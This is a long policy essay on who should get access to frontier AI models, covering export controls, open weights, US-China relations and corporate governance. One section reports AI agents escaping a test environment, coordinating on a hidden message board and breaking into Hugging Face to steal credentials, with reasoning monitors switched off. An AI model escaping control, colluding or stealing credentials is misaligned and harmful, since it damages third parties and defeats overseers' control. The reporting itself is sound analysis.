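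A developer could do the same with similar applicants. If 400 rural hospitals had roughly equal claims to 20 places, small differences in their scores would mean little, so drawing lots would be fairer than choosing by score. Researchers could then measure how much the model helped by comparing the hospitals that got places with those that didn't.

### How price rations access

Persad and colleagues don't consider ability to pay a plausible way to allocate scarce life-saving treatment. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a Jordanian survey of 754 people, only one person chose ability to pay as the most important principle for allocating organs.

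Allocating access by price is easier to defend for ordinary uses of AI. People who will pay a lot for computing power often have something valuable to do with it, and their money can buy more chips. But if the developer limits the number of users for safety, charging more only lets rich applicants outbid poor ones, without making any user less dangerous.

Even when a model is open to everyone, few people can afford to use it as heavily as its developer does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI had put the figure at just over $600 in mid-August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that use reached $23,000 a day at the top end.

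A university laboratory with five researchers would need $12,000 a day to match the October median, or about $4.4 million a year. The $50,000 the laboratory offered in the example would last about four days. OpenAI's costs are probably lower than its list prices, and a hospital checking its software may need far less than someone building new AI models. But public access on these terms may be of little use for research that competes with the developer's own or tries to check it.

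Cheaper models can help widen access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want governments to negotiate access to cost-effective models as well as the most capable ones. Developers can also give away credits, as Anthropic did for its Glasswing partners, but the developer still chooses who receives them.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the strongest form of equal access. All five applicants could download the model without asking anyone, and no company or official could later take it away. The hospitals could run it without sending patient records to an outside company, and the laboratory could examine and modify its inner workings. Toh and Jain oppose open weights for the most capable models, but accept that open weights bring large benefits, including better tools for neglected languages, independent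 audits and less dependence on a few companies.

But not everyone who may download a model can use it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what would qualify an AI system as a shared resource for development. An openly licensed system can remain out of reach of people who lack the data, computing power or skills to run it, and no AI system has yet gained formal recognition as a digital public good. The chips for a large open model can cost $200,000 or more, at least twice what the hospitals could offer for a place. They could instead rent computing power or, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, use smaller versions of such models, some of which run on a personal computer.

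The main objection is that attackers can download the model too. Toh and Jain add that people can publish altered versions, which others can alter again, and that nobody tests each new version.

A developer can restrict access to a model at first and publish the weights later if the model proves safe, but it can't withdraw published weights if the model proves dangerous. This is a good reason to wait before opening a model with exceptional hacking abilities, but not to keep it closed forever. Once attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere, restricting access mostly burdens people like the maintainers.

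In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that advocates of open models need a better answer to governments' security concerns. The filters that reassured American officials about Fable 5 don't work for open models, because users can train them away. Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones so that users can't easily restore the dangerous ones. If that worked, it would weaken the case for restricting open weights much more than another argument about freedom would.

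Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access: openly available models for learning, more capable models for research and development, with checks on users that tighten as capability rises, and frontier models for vetted organisations only. A public body would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier, so a moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision could be limited to vetted organisations.

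This avoids restricting harmless models because of fears about powerful ones, but it doesn't settle who gets a scarce place. At least four of the five applicants could claim a legitimate need for a frontier model. Toh and Jain also admit that restricting the top tier concentrates capability in fewer hands.

### When the developer keeps the model

A developer that uses a model only internally has allocated all access to itself. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some wanted to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, offering limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

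Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, at least until someone steals it. It protects less against a model that deceives its supervisors or escapes its controls, since employees still run it. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The developer also keeps most of the benefits. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The poll is small and covers only the company's own staff, but such a lopsided result suggests that internal access is a large advantage. A company that uses its best model to build a better one could extend its lead while outsiders know little about its models.

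Some benefits can still reach the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can build on the proof without using the model. But the company decides which problems the model works on and which results to share.

Anthropic has placed one limit on its own share. In the essay announcing the company's pause on general releases, Amodei wrote that it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a real but small sacrifice for a company in a race. If Anthropic kept a model internal for six months, the wait would cover about 8% of that time. The wait also doesn't give anyone else access. It would do more for fairness if the maintainers or outside evaluators could use the model during those two weeks.

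Leicht worries about governments as well as companies. If only developers and intelligence agencies can use the best models, and officials classify what they learn, nobody else can tell whether either group is right about the danger. Leicht expects governments to take more control anyway and wants outside evaluators to hold some of the expertise and authority, partly so that officials can't claim to be the only people who understand the risks.

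### Should independent researchers have a protected share?

The university laboratory does badly under most of the rules because it protects nobody directly. But everyone else may depend on its work. If it found a way around the model's safeguards, the developer could fix the problem before an attacker found it. Ee and Kraprayoon also warn that restricted access makes developers' claims hard to verify, including claims about how powerful a model like Mythos is. Those claims are often the reason for restricting access.

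Medicine offers a partial precedent. Persad and colleagues would sometimes give priority to people needed to save others, such as workers who make vaccines during an epidemic. They limit this priority to people who are indispensable, because many groups will claim to be essential. People would make similar claims to get into a protected share for researchers, and a company could fill that share with people it expected to be friendly to it.

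The harm from reserving places also depends on how many places there are. With only two, admitting the laboratory would mean turning away the maintainers or the water utility, and at least 40,000 people a year would go unprotected. With 100, reserving five would displace only applicants near the bottom of the list. A protected share is therefore easy to justify in a programme the size of Glasswing and much harder in a very small one.

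Researchers may not need full access, since they could study the model on the developer's computers under supervision. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests this arrangement for the most dangerous systems. Toh and Jain treat auditors and safety testers as a separate group who should have access to both upper tiers. To be useful, the researchers' share would have to include computing power, because heavy use is expensive. Someone other than the developer should choose the researchers, who should be free to publish unwelcome results, except for details that would help attackers.

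### A fair procedure for disputed choices

Reasonable people will still disagree about whether the water utility or the hospitals should come first. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) argue that when people can't agree on how to ration healthcare, a fair process can make the decision legitimate. The decision-maker must publish the reasons for each decision, and those affected must be able to agree that the reasons are relevant. Decisions must be open to revision in light of new evidence or arguments, and someone must make sure that these conditions are met. Public health systems in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden explicitly use this framework.

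*Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* describes a relevant reason as one that a fair-minded person would probably consider legitimate. The developer could therefore favour a company because its software protects 100 million people, but not because its chief executive knows the commerce secretary. An appeal would also give the hospitals a second chance. If they lost because they had nobody to run the model, they could hire an engineer and ask the developer to reconsider.

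The US government's list of trusted partners falls well short of these conditions because officials have not published their criteria. They could at least publish the order of priority and give each rejected applicant a reason, without revealing how they detect impostors.

A fair process can still produce an unfair result, and Daniels and Sabin add that justice limits what the process may decide, for example by ruling out discrimination. The process also needs a rule to apply. A sensible rule for the five applicants would first check each for individual risk and help those that could fix their problems. It would then rank them by how much harm access would prevent, with extra weight for those who can't protect themselves, and draw lots between near equals.

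The maintainers would almost certainly get the first place, because their figure is more than 12 times anyone else's. The second would probably go to the water utility, or to the hospitals if someone paid for the engineers. The bank offered the most money but would get neither place, though it would benefit from the maintainers' repairs if it uses their library.

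## Can one country decide for the rest of the world?

When US officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, businesses in Nairobi and Warsaw had to wait for it too. A few American companies make the strongest public models, so the US government can influence who uses them almost anywhere. In a 1 September ranking included in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models took the top four places and open-weight models the next four. The strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Most countries therefore depend on American or Chinese companies for the strongest models.

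An attacker can use a model against a bank abroad as easily as against one at home. When the US government decides how much risk is acceptable and who gets access, people in other countries therefore bear some of the risk and miss some of the benefits, but they can't vote in American elections. The all-affected principle would give them some influence. Americans are in the same position when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights.

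### How governments ration AI abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chip controls limit how many powerful models a country can train and run, whoever designed them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China's main AI chipmaker, Huawei, can't fill the gap. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

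Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects Huawei's shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to ease. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and should have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's chips do nearly 3 times as much computing per unit of memory as Huawei's, and by 2028 they should do 9 times as much. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

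This lead depends on American policy. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. CFR calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. Restrictions are also hard to enforce. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs something like a "know your customer" rule to find out who is really using American computing power.

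Governments can also give different countries different levels of access. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to American chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept China and Russia shut out. It would also have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

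Companies also limit who can use their models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by firms from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore therefore can't sign up, even though a Singaporean-owned one can.

The June ban on foreign nationals was more direct. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warns that such a ban also covers people who use the model indirectly. For example, if a company's sales software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model, that could count as an export even if the employee works in Chicago.

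### Who got access outside the United States

All 11 launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were American, including the only bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic later planned to include organisations in more than 15 countries, but the US administration had some influence over how far the programme could expand. Leicht writes that Anthropic wanted to expand it and "was stopped".

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen since testing began. These tests give Britain its own evidence about the danger, but no power over whether an American company releases a model.

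Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that a US order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, from Mythos Preview, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access.

Days after the ban, European leaders met Trump and AI executives at a G7 summit in France. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the directive. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. The spokesperson added that EU laws were "not up for negotiation". An Emirati minister told Axios that strategic partners should help set common standards, "rather than having something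 that gets imposed".

The ban also strengthened an existing push for independence. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to ensure that access to important AI does not depend on foreign governments. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Microsoft had already promised European customers that it would go to court to challenge any government order to suspend its services there, though it could lose.

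These plans may not bring independence soon. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, trails the Chinese leaders, and many governments are building on Chinese models instead. RUSI gives the example of Singapore's national AI programme, which uses Alibaba's Qwen. A country that does this still relies on foreigners for the next version, but once it has downloaded the weights, nobody in China or the US can switch off its copy.

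### Can American companies share models with other governments?

The unpublished White House framework may or may not prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. When Axios asked in August whether these governments could count as trusted partners, the White House and the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. In October, Conner still listed the question as open.

The part of the executive order that called for the framework creates no legal duties for companies, so it can't by itself make sharing illegal. A ban would have to come from another source, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department has shown it will use. A company that wants to stay on good terms with officials would probably ask them before sharing.

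The order could also delay allies without excluding them. Even if Britain's AISI counted as a trusted partner, it would have to wait for the US government's review and might start testing a month after Washington. The developer would then have less time before release to fix any problems AISI found.

### How long a restriction on a model can last

In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) recounts how the policy failed once encryption was freely available around the world. By then the restrictions mostly hurt American companies. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control, but a restriction on it loses most of its effect when someone else publishes a comparable model.

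Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. They trail closed models by 0.8 of a doubling and gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month, so they would close the gap in about 11 months if both trends continued. But open developers learn partly from closed models, and narrowing a gap is usually easier than closing it. The gap has also not been shrinking steadily. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that it was slightly larger than the three months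 Epoch AI had measured in October 2025.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The table shows when each estimate would predict an open model of equal ability.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Expected open equal to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mid-August 2026 |
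| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

The earlier dates were probably too early for hacking. AISI warns that its figure can't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* names the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking in October. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, so a lag of at least six months puts it level with closed models from mid-March or earlier, before Mythos Preview. It is still dangerous, since in Epoch AI's tests it turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

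Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it may have reason to stress how close they are to closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports that few people can run the best open models themselves. Mozilla's suggested set-up for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, needs at least 64 specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on one server is much further behind. These limits offer some protection against amateurs but hardly any against a foreign intelligence service, and criminals can rent access to a hosted copy.

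The 18-day export control on Fable 5 and the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 ended long before open models could have caught up, although Anthropic had found that a Chinese model could already do the particular tasks that worried officials about Fable 5. A six-month restriction on a new ability could also be useful. After a year, a restriction would mostly burden people who follow the rules, unless closed models had advanced again in a way that open models couldn't copy.

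AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A German power company without access can't use those models to search its own software for flaws during those months. It may benefit if an American partner repairs a program they both use, but its other software will be no safer when attackers get a similar model. A government that restricts a model to its own defenders may protect them while leaving everyone else almost as exposed as before.

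### What China's shortage of computing power implies

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000, which would make the share 5.5%.

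The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A site with 7% of that capacity is almost four doublings, or about 27 months, behind. Historical data lead to the same estimate, because the largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents.

Horinger should reach 141,000 by early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, it will be 5 million to 6.5 million by then, and Horinger will be at 2% to 3% of the record. That is a large assumption, since companies may run short of money or electricity first.

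China's models are about half a year behind American ones, while one of its largest data centres is more than two years behind. Both can be true because a developer can use several sites, rent chips abroad, copy published methods or train a model on the answers of a better one. Chip controls therefore can't delay China for long in matching a given American model. They do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run at once, and perhaps how quickly those companies can build the next one. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the number of copies could matter much more than it has so far.

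Leicht thinks a government could make its control last by using the most advanced AI to pull further ahead, watch for foreign competitors, and monitor how people make and use advanced chips. Governments couldn't do this with the printing press, because owning a better press doesn't stop anyone else from printing. Leicht's scenario is possible, but only if the United States keeps both its lead and its chip controls for years.

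RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American restrictions could let Chinese companies win the competition to sell models abroad. The White House framework doesn't constrain those companies, because it depends on developers wanting the US government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that", a source familiar with the framework told Axios.

One country can decide for the whole world if it chooses to publish, because a single developer can release an ability to everyone, permanently, by publishing a model's weights. If the country chooses to restrict the ability, it can only delay the rest of the world's access, because withholding it requires every developer that has it to hold back.

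### Who else claims authority

The EU has the strongest legal powers outside the United States and China. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office can demand documents and can either test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

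RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret threshold in the American system. But the EU's main threat is to keep a model out of Europe, which would also deprive Europeans of it. That threat can't get the EU a model that Washington bars a company from exporting, and the Act doesn't apply to a model that a company never offers in Europe. An attacker elsewhere could still use such a model against a European hospital.

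A UN General Assembly resolution in August 2025 created two bodies that include far more countries. The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, over American objections. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits at least once a year, but can't order a company to hand over data. Governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, but it can't bind any of them. The panel could still help countries without their own safety institute, because they would otherwise have to rely on companies and foreign governments for evidence.

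A treaty could require more, but only of countries that join it. The Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty requires countries that join to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it sets no limit on catastrophic risk and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

Other proposals would limit AI development directly. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict the systems' use.

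No AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exists, and the IAEA's own powers are limited. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites under agreements with each country. If they find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty. An AI agency that worked the same way could expose cheating by either country but couldn't punish it.

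### Could the United States and China agree?

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and their governments planned further talks for November. The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings during AI incidents. If a runaway American model broke into a Chinese power company, for example, officials could explain that it was an accident.

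The following week, Trump ruled out a joint venture with China to develop AI, arguing that it would mean "giving away secrets" to a rival, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. He had also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

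Countries that refuse a joint venture can still agree on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without designing any together. The United States and China would both suffer if a model escaped human control or helped terrorists start an epidemic, and Xi has said that the two countries have the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control.

But a country that believes it is winning has less reason to accept limits, and a country that is behind gives up less by proposing them. Xi's statements are therefore weak evidence of what China would give up. Analysts cited in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* expected competition over AI, chips and rare earths to prevent anything more than symbolic agreements.

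The gap in computing power between the United States and China makes even a simple limit hard to negotiate. If both countries capped their data centres at Horinger's size, the United States would have to give up about 95% of its largest site. If they set the cap at the size of Colossus 2, it might not constrain China for years. A fair deal might have to offer China something else, such as access to chips or medical AI, but Trump has rejected that kind of sharing.

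Checking compliance is difficult but possible. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity without China's help, partly from satellite images and cooling equipment, so a government could probably spot a data centre many times larger than an agreed limit. Satellites can't show what the chips are computing or find a model spread across many small sites. Checking an agreement about how companies train or test their models would require inspectors on site, and both governments would worry about spying. Reporting accidents requires neither inspectors nor an agreed size limit, so the two governments may be able to agree on an incident channel first.

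## Do the companies and officials who decide serve the public interest?

People who make decisions about AI can care about the public and still serve it badly. A chief executive who worries about extinction also has to keep up with competitors, and an official in charge of national security also answers to a president with political opponents. Outsiders can't measure anyone's sincerity, but they can look at what companies and officials gain from each choice, who can stop them, and what happened when those checks were tested in 2026.

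### Why careful companies might race

Suppose two AI companies must each choose either to be careful, taking extra time for testing and safeguards, or to move fast. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the companies, on an invented scale.

| | Company B is careful | Company B moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A moves fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

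If company B is careful, company A gets a payoff of 4 by moving fast and 3 by being careful. If B moves fast, A gets 1 by moving fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by moving fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both move fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require greed, since a company might value the lead only because it trusts itself more than its rival.

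A regulator could resolve this dilemma by penalizing companies that move fast. With a 2-point penalty, a fast company would get 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 1 against a fast one. Being careful would then be the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 1 point would work, as long as it applied to both companies and the regulator could tell which of them was moving fast.

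The companies could also stay careful without a regulator if they expected to face the same choice many times. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other moves fast, and then to move fast forever. A company that breaks the deal gains 1 point once and loses 2 points in every later round. A company does better by keeping the promise if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But if the companies think that the first to build self-improving AI will win for good, they may not expect another round. The deal also fails if neither company can see what the other is doing internally.

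The payoffs may be wrong. If executives believe that racing could kill them along with everyone else, moving fast against a careful rival might be worth only 2. Each company would then prefer to be careful if it could trust the other to do the same. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support fits this lower payoff, although backing a slowdown in public requires little sacrifice.

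OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped voluntarily in 2026, although in the original table neither company would ever do so. OpenAI paused some training in August. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

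These pauses count against the simplest version of the model, but they don't show that a company would accept a large loss. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that could have brought lawsuits and new rules, so stopping was partly in its own interest. Anthropic's delay is a better counterexample, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A year-long pause while rivals continued would be a much harder test.

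Even if both companies were careful, the public might face too much risk. The table includes only the companies' gains and losses, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be people outside them.

### Who can overrule the companies' leaders?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures that are supposed to stop investors from pushing them to take risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it disclosed a second safeguard, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own.

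According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

If every other shareholder wanted Anthropic to drop or add an expensive safeguard, they would lose, because they would have at most 49.9% of the vote. The structure therefore protects the founders' judgement, whether it is good or bad. Giving away most of their equity should weaken the founders' financial motives, but not their wish to win or their confidence that Anthropic should lead.

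The trust is therefore the main internal check on the founders. It could replace directors who ignored a danger, but it normally learns of decisions about risk only after they are made. Its power over the board has no end date, although the company's rules allow that power to be changed.

OpenAI's structure was seriously tested in 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive but couldn't make the company accept their decision. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board got a new chair, Bret Taylor, in the aftermath, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

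In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests other than its shareholders'. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers this concession especially important. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release.

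The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. This is better evidence than a written policy, but OpenAI has not said when or why the delays happened.

The committee's independence is more doubtful. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The scorecard also reports that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors appointed in July run companies that are major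 OpenAI customers. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have staff to help them with oversight.

### What OpenAI's checks missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several earlier opportunities to stop them. From 12 May, AI agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

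About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

By September, the public still didn't know whether anyone had told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about the warnings. Either the committee wasn't told, and its power to halt a release was useless because the damage happened during testing, or it was told and failed to act in time. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them in environments without proper isolation.

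California sued OpenAI on 16 November in response to the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

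According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, far too little to change companies' incentives in an AI race. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct could matter much more. No court has ruled on the allegations.

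### Who can edit the evaluators' reports?

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company, could notice problems that directors don't hear about. Anthropic gave six METR employees this access in October 2026, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

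| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Employees can speak to METR much as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance; Apollo must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else |
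| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can seek them for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Right to discuss redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic sets tighter terms for less trusted evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

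According to Apollo's announcement, cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. However, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

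Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

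Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank doesn't hire its examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change. AI companies choose their evaluators, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that they can limit the evaluators' access or do without them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's harsh reviews of Anthropic suggest that this pressure hasn't silenced it.

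### The staff who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. After his resignation, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put that risk at more than 10%.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

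People who resign in protest tend to be those who disagree most, so these departures can't show what most employees think. Robinson's criticism still deserves weight because the person who writes a company's safety reports is unusually well placed to compare them with what happens inside it. In October, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, but if they all did, fewer people would remain to object to a dangerous decision.

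### Do the companies shape the rules in their own favour?

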